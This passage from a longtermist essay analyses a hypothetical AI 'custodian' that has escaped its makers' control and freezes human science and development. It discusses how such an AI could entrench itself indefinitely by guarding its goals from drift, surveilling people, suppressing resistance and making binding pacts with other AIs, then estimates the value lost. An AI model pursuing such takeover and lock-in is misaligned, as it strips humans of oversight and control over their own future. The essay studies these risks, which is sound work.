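It would therefore restrict AI research first, together with chipmaking and large-scale computing. Chips are easier to control than algorithms because factories and data centres are hard to hide, whereas people can work on algorithms with pencil and paper. Building advanced AI currently takes enormous resources, so a rival superintelligence is mostly a Type-2a danger, but better algorithms could make it a Type-1 danger. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given AI every year, a cap on computing power would have to become a thousand times stricter within a decade. A custodian that relied on a cap alone would eventually have to restrict even small devices,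 so it would probably have to restrict research on algorithms as well.

Next, the custodian would have to stop engineered pathogens if it wanted people to survive, though they can't infect a computer. Nanotechnology could threaten both people and machines, especially if it let someone make chips in secret. Most energy research would be harmless at a small scale, but a group with enough energy could run a large hidden computer or attack the custodian's equipment. Rockets are dangerous mainly because they can take people far from the custodian. A settlement around the nearest star would be over four light-years away, so any police there would have to act without waiting for instructions from home.

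### How far would one ban reach?

A thought experiment by Bostrom shows how a ban on one thing can spread. Suppose the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could make a nuclear bomb with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. The American government might ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, which would mean closing university physics departments. It could not explain why without giving away the secret. The physicists who had lost their jobs would speculate about the reason, and some would work it out. Even if nobody in America talked, foreign scientists would make the same discovery.

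The government would then have to restrict the materials. It could ban glass and confiscate batteries and magnets, but metal is too widespread to eliminate. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, and the government enforces the bans with informers, police raids and executions on the spot. A ban on glass alone would take away microscopes, telescopes and test tubes, and so end much of biology, astronomy and chemistry.

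Chips would be easier to control than glass, because only a few factories make the most advanced ones. But much of science now depends on them. A CT scanner, for example, uses a computer to turn X-ray measurements into a picture of the inside of the body. Drug researchers use computers to simulate how a molecule will bind to a protein, and some of their best tools are AI systems.

The harm to medicine from a ban on powerful computers would depend on where the custodian set the limit. Hospitals were using CT scanners in the 1970s, with computers far weaker than a modern phone, so they could keep their scanners even under a fairly strict cap. Drug simulations would suffer much more, and AI tools would be the first to go. The custodian could also supply the computing and medicines people lost, much as Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could synthesise DNA for everyone,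 so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines. People would still have good hospitals, but they could no longer improve them without the custodian's help.

### Four ways to run custody

The harshest way to prevent a rival is a low-technology reservation, as in Tegmark's "reversion" scenario. Its residents could still do mathematics, like the zookeeper's captives, and they could classify plants and record the weather. With lenses, they could repeat most of Galileo's observations, but they could not do modern chemistry or genetics. Bostrom points out that survivors of a collapse would pass a dangerous insight down the generations and could use it as soon as they could make glass and generators again. The custodian would therefore have to keep watching the residents or make them forget what they knew.

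Under science by permission, people could work in any approved field, perhaps with far better equipment than we have. But the custodian would face the same dilemma as Szilard. If it explained why it had refused an experiment, it would spread the dangerous idea, and if it refused without explanation, the pattern of refusals would show researchers where to look. It could hide the dangerous experiments by refusing many harmless ones too, but that would block a lot of ordinary science, and nobody else could tell which refusals were necessary.

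Open science under surveillance would leave much more of science intact. Researchers would study what they liked, while AI police watched the computers and laboratory robots and stepped in only when someone came close to building a rival AI. An interruption would still give researchers a clue, but a less useful one, because the police would also control what people could build. The losses would be concentrated in AI and whatever depended on it. Tegmark's gatekeeper is a version of this arrangement, and it is just as uncertain how large a gap it would leave in human knowledge.

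A custodian would probably use the fewest resources by keeping people in a computed world, as uploads or with their bodies in storage, without access to physical machinery. One commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* imagined AIs that respect existing beings enough to leave them alone, but give humanity only a virtual world with no prospect of growth. People there could still study mathematics and human society, and could do some engineering by designing and testing machines that obeyed the simulated laws. But physicists could discover only what the custodian had programmed, unless it passed on accurate measurements from outside. The custodian would still need to limit how much computing people could use, or someone might build a superintelligence inside the simulation and try to break out. Moving people there without their consent also might not count as sparing them, since Greenblatt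 counts it as death if they would object to it on reflection.

### Does anything need a limit except resources?

Some people who expect AIs to take control think that a custodian would need to limit only humanity's resources, not its technology or quality of life. An AI with mature technology would already know how to make the best possible medicines and machines, and it could share that knowledge using almost no resources. But it couldn't create more matter or energy. It would also have no practical use for people, so it would not harm them as a by-product of exploiting them, the way farmers harm animals to produce cheap meat. If it kept people away from anything that could threaten it, they could live as well as their share of matter and energy allowed.

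This argument is persuasive for an AI that wants people to do well and has already made itself safe. It is less persuasive for an AI that only wants people to exist, because it may not care enough to make the small effort of sharing good technology. A fixed share of resources also limits development eventually, since a finite amount of matter can hold only so many people and so much information. But that limit is far above anything humans have reached, and knowledge could grow for a very long time before reaching it. People might have little left to discover, as under Tegmark's benevolent dictator, but not because of any ban.

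### What security does not explain

A custodian AI guarding against a rival would have good reason to stop advanced AI research and to control chip factories, large computers and distant settlements. It would have some reason to limit human capacities, since an enhanced or uploaded person might become the rival. It would have hardly any reason to stop people from having children, because the policing needed would grow in proportion to the population and would still take few resources. It would also gain no safety by stopping medicine that only keeps people healthy, most astronomy, or arguments about justice, unless people concluded from those arguments that they should rise up against it.

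People in custody could learn something about the AI from what it banned. If it closed the chip factories but let everyone live for 300 years, it would probably be worried about a rival. If it capped births but let physics research continue, it would probably be saving resources. Suppressing new religions would suggest that it wanted to keep people as they were. A ban on nearly all technology would be harder to interpret, because it could come from an AI with the same wish or from one too weak or too indifferent to supervise people more selectively.

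## Could a custodian keep the freeze in place forever?

Whether a freeze is a catastrophe or only a delay depends on how long the custodian can stay in control and whether it keeps the freeze as a goal.

### Why human regimes end

Rulers die, and their successors are often weaker or want something else. Oliver Cromwell's Protectorate in England collapsed within a year of his death because his son Richard could not control the army. Revolts succeed when soldiers and police stop obeying orders. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German security forces let about 70,000 demonstrators march, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany after twelve years. Rulers can also lose faith in their own system, and by 1991 few Soviet officials would fight to save communism.

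An AI custodian would escape most of these dangers. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate it closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. No successor would change course and no officer would refuse an order. A custodian AI could staff its regime with copies of itself from the start. If it ruled the whole planet, it would have no foreign enemies on Earth. But if it kept learning, it might still come to want something other than the freeze.

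MacAskill adds that new technology has often upset existing powers, and that this will stop once a civilisation has discovered nearly everything. A reader of his summary on the Effective Altruism Forum argued more generally that values and institutions change largely because technology, economies and populations do, so they will change more slowly when those slow down. A freeze would bring that slowdown early, at whatever level of development the custodian chose. It would therefore help to preserve itself, because a society without new machines or growing cities would have fewer of the upheavals that might end the freeze.

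### What lock-in means

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools and sets. The Crooked Timber blog post *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* calls it contentious to say that history shows this pattern of early flexibility and later rigidity. The argument that a freeze could last rests on what AI could do that no earlier regime could, so it doesn't depend on this pattern.

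Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, called his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”* and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) gave a detailed argument in *AGI and Lock-In*. They define a feature of the world as locked in when people could not have predicted its long-run form beforehand, but afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real chance.

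MacAskill accepts this as the best definition available but finds the word awkward because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. In the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change things but never do. AI custody is similar, because the custodian could end the freeze at any time.

### How an AI could keep the same goal for a billion years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work human minds do, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They don't claim that anyone will do this. They describe an institution that people might build, but their argument applies equally to a custodian AI acting on its own behalf.

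The custodian would begin by storing its goal as a working mind. Written rules are short, and later readers disagree about how they apply to cases the writers never imagined. A stored mind can answer questions about new cases. MacAskill compares consulting such a mind to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution.

Next, it would have to protect the stored mind from decay. The economist Philip Trammell asked beneath *AGI and Lock-In* how much extra storage would keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years with less than a 1 percent chance of error. Finnveden took an error rate from ordinary computer memory, in which each bit has about a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping on a given day. A single bit then has only a 0.4 percent chance of surviving a billion years unchanged. Suppose that the computer keeps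 five copies of every bit and resets them each day to whatever the majority says. An error now lasts only if three of the five flip on the same day, which has a probability of about

10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³².

A petabyte has about a 99.99 percent chance of surviving intact for a billion years. Keeping five such stores in different places, and replacing any destroyed store within a day, gives a similar chance of surviving earthquakes and human error, so 25 times the storage is enough. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that someone keeps replacing old hardware. Failures would not be independent if the software that runs all five stores had a fault.

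Trammell then wondered whether a civilisation that spent 96 percent of its storage on backups would lose to less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers, would need this much protection.

Copying alone does not keep a working AI loyal to its original goal, because the AI has to learn to deal with new situations, and learning might change what it wants. If an AI stored its goals separately from its other knowledge, it could protect them like any other file, but humans seem to store their values across countless habits and intuitions, and AIs may do the same. An institution could address this by reloading the original AI from time to time to check its successors. If they disagreed, a cautious institution could keep its AIs away from whatever caused the disagreement. In the extreme case, it would halt its own philosophical and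 even technological progress, but if it stopped inventing too early, it might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable. Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to.

A custodian that had escaped its makers' control would have to ensure that its successors shared its values, a problem its makers had failed to solve. The problem would be easier for the custodian because it could copy its own mind, while its makers had to put human values into a new kind of mind.

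The last step is to prevent disruption from outside. The argument assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Because its copies would be spread across the Earth, only a global disaster could destroy it. Natural disasters on that scale are rare and do most of their damage by blocking sunlight for a few years, which an AI with other energy sources could survive. The institution would also watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or settling uninhabited parts of space. A custodian guarding against a rival superintelligence would ban much the same things.

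A custodian without all this in place on the first day would still be vulnerable, but it could make itself permanent in stages. MacAskill describes a government that can hold power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and uses those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

### Could its goals drift?

The programmer Wei Dai raised the hardest objection to this scheme in the comments on *AGI and Lock-In*. In his example, a civilisation wants to fill the universe with matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds an argument for a design that seems twice as efficient. The argument convinces the AIs because of a flaw in how they all reason, and the new design produces something other than pleasure. Reloading the original AI would not help, because it has the same flaw. Dai doubted that anyone could build a filter that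 reliably blocks such arguments.

Finnveden's answer was to be "unreasonably conservative" by giving most AIs narrow jobs, letting a few work on engineering, and letting none do anything that looks like ethics or philosophy. He thought this was feasible but a bad idea. Dai replied that technology and philosophy are hard to separate, because new technology often raises philosophical questions about how to use it safely. Dai also argued that a lock-in method that wasted 99 percent of the universe's potential would not be worth it.

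The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality brings stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely yet often change their values, and that software "consistently rots". These analogies are weaker for an AI that can consult its original self, because a city council has no way to bring back its founders. Software rots mainly because everything around it changes while the program stays the same, and the humans in a custodian's care, at least, would change very little.

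*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives another reason to expect change. It argues that an intelligence stays adaptable by holding many values at once, and that an AI fixated on one goal would never get beyond a narrow niche. A custodian with many values might shift the balance among them over time. But it could also record its original balance and restore it, so the argument counts more against a custodian with a single goal than against one whose values are stable.

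Drift in the AI's values could easily make things worse for the people in custody. If an AI keeps humans alive only because of a preference on which it spends a billionth of its resources, a small change in its values would be enough to make it stop. Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* summarises Yudkowsky and Soares's book as holding that we can't predict from an AI's training what it will want long afterwards. If that's right, people in custody shouldn't count on drift to free them.

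### What if there are several AIs?

A group of custodians might quarrel, and one might offer humans better terms. In comments on MacAskill's summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a sceptic argued that powers that lock themselves in will lose to those that can still change. Another commenter thought that light is too slow to keep settlements around different stars coordinated, so they would diverge.

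Both arguments make a uniform galaxy less likely. They apply less to people confined to the Solar System, where a signal from the Sun reaches Neptune in about four hours, so their guards could stay in constant touch. MacAskill also expects that star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer, in which case a kinder AI around another star might be unable to intervene.

Bargaining between AIs could even make the freeze harder to end. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that advanced AI could make agreements binding indefinitely, even if both parties came to regret them. Two AIs that distrusted each other might both promise never to give humans advanced technology, because each feared the other would arm humans, and build enforcers that neither could switch off. War between the AIs would break such a deal, but humans would be living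 where it was fought.

### Release, rescue and revolt

Perhaps the most promising way out is for the custodian to change its mind. A custodian that feared a rival might relent as it grew stronger, but one that wanted to preserve people or save resources would not have that reason to relent. MacAskill notes that even a global dictator might later give up power or reflect on their values, though he thinks reflection is less likely without open debate and critics to answer. Reflection would be even harder for a custodian AI, because the precautions that protect its goals from bad arguments would also shut out good ones, and if it had banned its own moral philosophy, it could never discover that the freeze was wrong.

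Another civilisation might end the freeze from outside. Hanson expects expanding aliens to reach us in roughly a billion years, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that these aliens could be stronger than the custodian. By then the Sun will have made the Earth uninhabitable, so any surviving humans would have to be living elsewhere. The aliens would also have no obvious reason to free them, unless the custodian had spared people because it expected someone to reward it.

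Of the things that might end the freeze, human resistance looks the weakest once the custodian is secure. The AI researcher David Duvenaud told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because the states needed them, and that this need will end. A general strike cannot hurt a ruler whose workers are all machines. MacAskill thinks a regime after AGI might not need to watch its subjects, because it could design people who endorse it. Resistance would have its best chance in the first years, when the AI might still depend on human factories and power stations, but a weak custodian is also the most likely to kill people it can't control.

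### A small chance of release

Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance in each century that the freeze ends, by any route, and people go free. The expected wait is 1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000 centuries, or 100,000 years. That is about a third of the time *Homo sapiens* has existed, but only a ten-thousandth of the billion years for which the Earth may stay habitable. If the chance stays constant, release within a million years is almost certain, so the freeze would be a very long delay.

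MacAskill's idea of escape velocity suggests that the chance of the freeze ending in any given century would fall as the custodian became more entrenched. If that chance started at 0.1 percent and halved every century, the total chance of the freeze ever ending would be only about 0.2 percent.

| Time since the freeze began | Chance of release by then, at a constant 0.1% per century | Chance of release by then, if the rate halves every century |
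|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 years | 10% | 0.2% |
| 100,000 years | 63% | 0.2% |
| 1 million years | over 99.99% | 0.2% |

We can learn very little from the first century about whether a freeze is permanent. That depends on whether some chance of release survives all the custodian's efforts to remove it. Revolt gets harder as the custodian grows stronger, and persuasion gets harder if the custodian stops considering arguments. The arrival of aliens doesn't become less likely as the custodian grows stronger, but it may be a billion years away. The chance of release in any given century therefore seems more likely to fall over time if the custodian wants the freeze to last, and to stay constant if the custodian hasn't thought much about it.

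People also have to survive until they are released. If each century brings a chance *r* of release and a chance *e* of everyone dying, the chance that they ever go free is *r*/(*r* + *e*). With *r* at 0.1 percent and *e* at 1 percent, that is about 9 percent, even though release would be certain if they could wait forever.

People who got out of the freeze after 100,000 years might find little room left to expand. Light crosses the Milky Way in about that time, and MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output would power small, very fast probes to every star system in the galaxy. If settled systems are easy to defend, others could own nearly all the galaxy's systems by then. The people who got out could resume science, medicine and moral argument, but their population growth would depend on whoever had reached the stars first.

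## How can the loss be measured?

A freeze that ends after 100,000 years costs far less than one that never ends. To say how much less, we have to add up how well humanity does over time. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, does this with a graph. Time runs along the bottom, and the height of the curve, *v*(*t*), is the amount of value humanity produces at each moment. A classical utilitarian would measure the height by everyone's happiness minus everyone's suffering, and someone else could also count knowledge, art or equality. The value of the whole future, *V*, is the area under the curve from now until humanity ends at time τ:

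*V* = ∫ *v*(*t*) d*t* = *v̄* × τ,

where *v̄* is the average height.

Measuring the loss as an area under a graph of value over time only works if value can be added up, at least roughly, and if each bit of it belongs to a particular time. Ord points out that personal freedoms or unbreakable rules may matter in ways that no total captures, so the graph can't measure the wrong of ruling people without their consent. The method also counts a rising future as equal to a falling one with the same area, which some philosophers reject.

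Ord compares the whole future with the present century by multiplying the number of centuries left by the average century's value as a multiple of ours. Extinction tomorrow would reduce the number of centuries left to zero, while a permanent freeze would not change that number but would hold the multiple at one.

### Four ways to change the curve

Ord distinguishes four simple changes to the curve, each with an opposite. In the table, *v*₀ is the curve's height now and *v*τ its height at the end. The last column assumes that humanity ends on a date that progress does not affect, such as when the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable.

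| Change (and opposite) | Example | New curve | Effect on total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement (delay) | All progress comes *d* years sooner | *v*(*t* + *d*) | (*v*τ − *v*₀) × *d* |
| Speed-up (slow-down) | People achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101 | *v*(*s* × *t*) | (*v*τ − *v̄*) × (1 − 1/*s*) × τ |
| Gain (loss) | Someone saves a species that would have been gone for good | *v*(*t*) + *a* | *a* × τ |
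| Enhancement (diminution) | Better values guide humanity ever after | *m* × *v*(*t*) | (*m* − 1) × *v̄* × τ |

A temporary freeze delays the curve, which runs flat for *d* years and then continues as it would have done. The loss is therefore (*v*τ − *v*₀) × *d*. This loss is the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion.

Ord's formulas are for small changes, and he leaves large ones for later work. But a permanent freeze is easy to place on his graph as the limit of a slow-down. If progress runs at half speed, the new curve is *v*(*t*/2), and if it runs at zero speed, the curve stays at *v*(0). The loss is (*v̄* − *v*₀) × τ, which grows with both the height humanity could have reached and the time it had left.

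Ord observes that a scientist who makes a discovery usually just brings it forward, because somebody else would have made it later. For the same reason, missing a discovery usually only delays it. After a permanent freeze, nobody makes the discovery later, so people never get a cure that was one year away.

The date of humanity's end might depend on progress. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* considers an invention that, like one of Bostrom's black balls, kills everyone soon after its discovery. Delaying progress by *d* years would then give humanity *d* extra years at its present level. A permanent freeze might prevent the invention altogether. Even so, if people would live ten times as well without the freeze, they would need to survive only a tenth as long to do equally well overall.

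### A billion years on one planet

A custodian that froze human development would probably also keep people away from other stars, and the two losses are easy to confuse. Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of human life. On Earth alone, he supposes that a billion people could live sustainably for a billion years. If each of them lives for a century, the number of lives is

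(10⁹ people × 10⁹ years) ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶.

That is 10¹⁸ years of life, so losing the stars reduces the total by a factor of 10¹⁶ even without any loss of development. If we compared a frozen humanity on Earth with a free one spread across the galaxies, nearly all of the difference would come from the missing stars. The fair comparison is between a frozen humanity and a free one that both have one planet.

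A frozen humanity could still live all 10¹⁶ of those lives if the custodian protected it from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But it would miss the progress that, according to Bostrom, could make future lives considerably better than the average life today by partly overcoming disease, poverty, injustice and the limits of human biology.

Suppose that the quality of life could eventually be ten times what it is when the freeze begins, and that without a freeze it would rise by only 1 percent a century. Reaching the ceiling would take ln 10 ÷ ln 1.01 ≈ 231 centuries, or about 23,000 years. With the starting quality set at 1, a free humanity spends nearly all of its billion years at 10, so its quality summed over those years is almost exactly 10 billion. A permanently frozen humanity stays at 1 and gets 1 billion, losing 90 percent of the value it could have had.

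A freeze of 10,000 years delays progress, so the loss is (10 − 1) × 10,000 = 90,000 out of 10 billion, or about 0.001 percent. About a hundred billion people would live and die during that freeze, roughly as many as have ever lived. Yet they would bear only about 8 percent of the loss, because quality would not have risen much in their lifetimes anyway. The rest would fall on their descendants, who would take the next 23,000 years to reach a ceiling on quality that they would otherwise have reached sooner.

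The result for a temporary freeze depends heavily on how long humanity lasts, and the result for a permanent one hardly does.

| Humanity lasts | Permanent freeze loses | 10,000-year freeze loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 90% | 0.001% |
| 1 million years | 90% | 0.9% |
| 100,000 years | 88% | 10% |

The growth rate has very little effect on the size of the loss. If quality rose by only 0.1 percent a century, humanity would need 230,000 years to reach the ceiling, but the delay would reduce its billion-year total by only about a hundredth of a percent. Someone who expects very slow progress therefore has almost as much to lose from a permanent freeze as someone who expects a golden age next century.

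This conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that a year of good life is worth the same whenever it happens. Economists often discount later benefits, and at a discount rate of 1 percent a year, the permanent freeze would lose only about 1 percent of the future's value, because the ceiling is too far away to count for much. Ord rejects such discounting, as most moral philosophers do. He cites experiments in which people choosing for others, such as future generations, were roughly indifferent to when the benefits came.

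The other assumption is that quality has a ceiling. If quality instead grew by 1 percent a century until the end, a 10,000-year freeze would make every later moment worth less than it would otherwise have been, and 63 percent of the total would be lost. But after a billion years of such growth, each life would be better than ours by a factor with about 43,000 digits. Ord, too, doubts that value could keep growing exponentially for so long.

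### How high is the ceiling?

If people could live *k* times as well as they do when the freeze begins, a permanent freeze loses about 1 − 1/*k* of the achievable value. That is 9 percent if *k* is 1.1, half if *k* is 2, and 99.9 percent if *k* is 1,000. People who disagree about how much a freeze destroys therefore mostly disagree about *k*.

The custodian has some control over this number, because *k* depends on the level at which it stops people. An AI that cured every disease and ended poverty on its first day might raise the quality of life fivefold before freezing it. If the ceiling is ten times the starting level, the permanent loss would then be half instead of nine tenths. At 1 percent growth a century, free people would take 16,000 years to catch up, and until then people in custody would be better off.

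Wealth alone probably cannot produce a tenfold ceiling. Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling adds the same amount, which we can count as one unit. Suppose that life is barely worth living at some subsistence income, and that people in custody have 64 times that income, or six doublings. To be ten times as well off, they would need to be 60 doublings above subsistence, which is about 18 million billion times their current income. But making them a thousand times richer would add about ten doublings and raise their wellbeing from 6 to 16, so a freeze that prevented this would still lose over 60 percent of the wellbeing they could have had.

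There may be a limit to how well a human life can go, however much people own. If people in custody rate their lives at 8 out of 10, and no one can exceed 10, then *k* appears to be 1.25 and the freeze loses a fifth of the value a life could have. But this assumes that 0 is the point where life has no value for the person living it. If that point is 5, people in custody are 3 points above it and could have been 5 above it, so the loss is 40 percent. If they rate their lives at 5.5, the loss is 90 percent, so *k* can be 10 without superhuman bliss when lives under the custodian are only slightly good.

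Ord has a different reason for expecting a high ceiling. The best moments of people's lives are far better than their average ones, so lives could be vastly better if people had more of those moments. Suppose that 1 percent of someone's hours are 20 times as good as their average hour. If half of their hours were like that, their life would be about ten times as good. This assumes that such moments would stay as good if they were common, but many of them, such as weddings, may be good partly because they are rare.

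*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays partly written with Moorhouse, cites a survey that asked people to compare the two most intense experiences of their lives. Over half said the most intense was at least twice as intense as the second. This suggests that even people's most intense experiences differ greatly in strength, but people have no agreed unit for intensity, and an intense experience is not always a good one. MacAskill and Moorhouse also quote Dostoevsky, who wrote that one might give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy, though they think this is probably an exaggeration.

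One could also doubt a high ceiling by holding that the value of the future as a whole is bounded. On such a view, once enough people have lived good lives, more or better ones add very little. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free, and nature thrives. In an example with made-up numbers, this utopia achieves 0.8 of the best feasible value on a bounded view and only 0.0001 on an unbounded one. Science continues in that utopia, so it isn't frozen. But someone who holds a bounded view could think that 10¹⁶ comfortable lives are most of what anyone should hope for, and that a freeze would lose little.

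MacAskill and Moorhouse think that few plausible views are so easily satisfied. If the bound applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is too small to come near it, and each extra good life counts almost in full. If the bound applies only to what humanity adds, the result depends largely on whether good and bad things are added together or separately. If they are added separately, the good can approach its limit while the bad keeps growing. A frozen humanity would then do badly, because any disease or cruelty left at the freeze could go on for a billion years with nothing to offset it. If they are added together, a bounded view can be satisfied fairly easily, but tiny changes in the balance of good and bad can then turn a huge future from worthless to nearly ideal, which MacAskill and Moorhouse find hard to believe.

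If the ceiling is ten, a permanent freeze loses 90 percent of the future's value, which is about where Ord puts the threshold for an existential catastrophe and is the higher of the two figures that Greaves would accept. If the ceiling is three, the freeze loses two thirds and falls short of that threshold. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that people who care about the long term should not focus exclusively on existential risk, since doing so would make sense only if likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post on the same subject, guessed that most lock-ins that lead away from the best outcomes leave less than 10 percent of the value. A freeze would fit that guess only if the ceiling is above ten.

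### One uncorrected mistake

MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a reason to think that *k* could be very large even if people never become much happier. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the essays in the series, suggests that the value of the future may be a product of many factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, rather than a sum. A single low factor would then make the total value low. Six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78, but their product is 0.02.

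MacAskill and Moorhouse give past, present and possible future examples of such mistakes. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or savage punishments, and often even the victims did not see that these were wrong. Today people keep tens of billions of animals a year in miserable conditions, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think this suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human welfare. Future societies might mistreat digital minds, or fill the world with blissful beings that have no friendships or knowledge when those things turn out to matter most.

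A freeze of moral understanding could preserve a mistake like this for a billion years. Suppose there are five factors, and custody begins with four of them at 0.9 and one at 0.1, so their product is 0.066. If people later noticed the mistake and raised the bad factor to 0.9, the product would be 0.59, nine times as much. To make that improvement, people would need to learn that they were wrong and be able to act on it, but they wouldn't need better brains or larger incomes.

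The AI custodian might correct the mistake on its own. It could end factory farming by supplying meat grown from cells, and the animals would be just as well off whether or not people understood why ending it mattered. But if the AI failed to detect the mistake, or had no goal of correcting it, people would have no way to correct it themselves.

Multiplying the factors assumes that a flaw in one reduces the value of all the others, but some flaws don't work that way. Chronic pain may leave a happily married person much worse off, but it doesn't make the marriage nearly worthless. If we averaged the same five factors instead, correcting the mistake would raise the total from 0.74 to 0.9, so the freeze would lose less than a fifth of the value.

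The model can also undercut the case against a freeze. If each of the five factors is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, the average future is worth 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, while the best feasible one is worth about 0.48. If a custodian froze humanity with every factor at exactly 0.5, the frozen future would also be worth about 0.03, over 90 percent less than the best feasible future but no less than the average free one. This result follows from assuming that free people correct their mistakes no better than chance. MacAskill and Moorhouse chose that assumption to show how hard a near-best future is to reach by chance, and they discuss separately whether people would aim for one. The case against freezing moral understanding therefore needs some evidence that free people do find and fix their errors.

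These fractions can also make a frozen future sound worse than it would be to live in. Fin Moorhouse warned in a *Better Futures* discussion thread that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one need not be barren or hollow. Our own world with all its harm and pain removed might be worth no more.

### What if the custodian caps the population?

This section has so far assumed a constant population. Better technology might let the Earth support perhaps ten billion people at a time instead of Bostrom's one billion, and a custodian could forbid that increase. The size of the resulting loss depends on how much we value additional people.

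Each figure in the table is the share of value lost compared with a future in which population and quality of life both rise tenfold and stay there. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so nine billion missing people account for nine tenths of the value at any moment. Other views count each additional person for less. The table uses one in which value rises with the square root of the population, so four times as many equally happy people are worth twice as much. On a third view, only the average wellbeing at each moment matters.

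| View | Quality frozen, population grows | Population capped, quality grows | Both frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| Square root of population | 90% | 68% | 97% |
| Average wellbeing at each moment | 90% | 0% | 90% |

Freezing quality causes the same 90 percent loss on all three views, so people who disagree about population can still agree about that loss. The loss from the cap ranges from zero to 90 percent, depending on the view. Even on the average view, the cap could do harm indirectly, by stopping parents from having children they want or by leaving fewer people to make discoveries.

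On critical-level views, a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above some positive level, and a life below that level makes the total worse. Suppose the critical level is 2 a year and the custodian freezes wellbeing at 1. Each person then adds −1 a year, so a population of one billion adds −1 billion a year and a population of ten billion adds −10 billion. Capping the population at one billion instead of ten billion would therefore make the frozen future ten times less bad. On these views, a custodian that freezes wellbeing below the critical level does more harm if it also lets the population grow.

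Strict person-affecting views shrink the loss much further, because they count only harm to particular people. Parfit pointed out that who is born depends on exactly when their parents conceive, so large changes in history soon lead to entirely different people. A few generations after the takeover, nobody alive would have existed without the freeze. The freeze therefore can't have made them worse off, and it can't have made people who were never born worse off either.

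The only people who lose are then those alive at the start and perhaps a few born soon afterwards. If quality of life would have risen by 1 percent a century, someone with 50 years left to live loses about a quarter of one percent of their remaining wellbeing. If it would have risen by 1 percent a year, they lose 23 percent. Their loss depends on the growth rate, and a ceiling 23,000 years away does not affect it.

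## What is lost when human discovery stops?

Research brings benefits such as vaccines, but it also lets people know things, such as how old the universe is. Those who make a discovery also achieve something, which is different from knowing it. The calculations so far treat knowledge only as a means to better lives. By that measure, a custodian could end human science without any loss if it gave people every benefit their own research would have produced.

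### Could the custodian just tell us?

An AI custodian could provide the benefits of discovery without sharing the knowledge behind them. Aspirin relieved patients' headaches for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. An AI could likewise supply cancer drugs without explaining how they work. People would lose the benefits only if it withheld them, but they would depend on it completely, since nobody else would know how to make the drugs.

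Knowledge is almost as easy to pass on. People learn nearly everything they know from others, and a student can understand relativity from a textbook. An AI might not even need to teach. *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom's book about life after superintelligence has gone well, considers AI that edits people's brains to add knowledge without any study. One reader, David Udell, concluded in *David Udell's Shortform* that it would then be "just masochism" to study in order to learn.

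A custodian guarding against rivals would not explain how to build another AI like itself, and people could not check what it did tell them. Today a sceptic can repeat an experiment, or at least rely on competing laboratories to expose each other's mistakes. If the custodian had closed the laboratories, it would be people's only source, and it might have reasons to mislead them. Even when their beliefs were true, they would not be in a position to know it.

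An AI custodian can't give people the achievement of discovery, because telling them an answer takes away their chance to find it. It could preserve that chance only by withholding the answer. A person's discovery can still be an achievement if the AI made it first. Leibniz worked out calculus after Newton but independently of him, and his work is no less impressive for being later.

But cancer kills about ten million people a year, and a custodian that hid a cure so that researchers could have the satisfaction of finding it would be monstrous. It might reveal cures and keep quiet about purely theoretical questions, but it's hard to know which of them will stay that way. Number theory had little practical use until the 1970s, when cryptographers built a widely used method of encryption on it.

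| What the custodian does | Benefits | Knowledge | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
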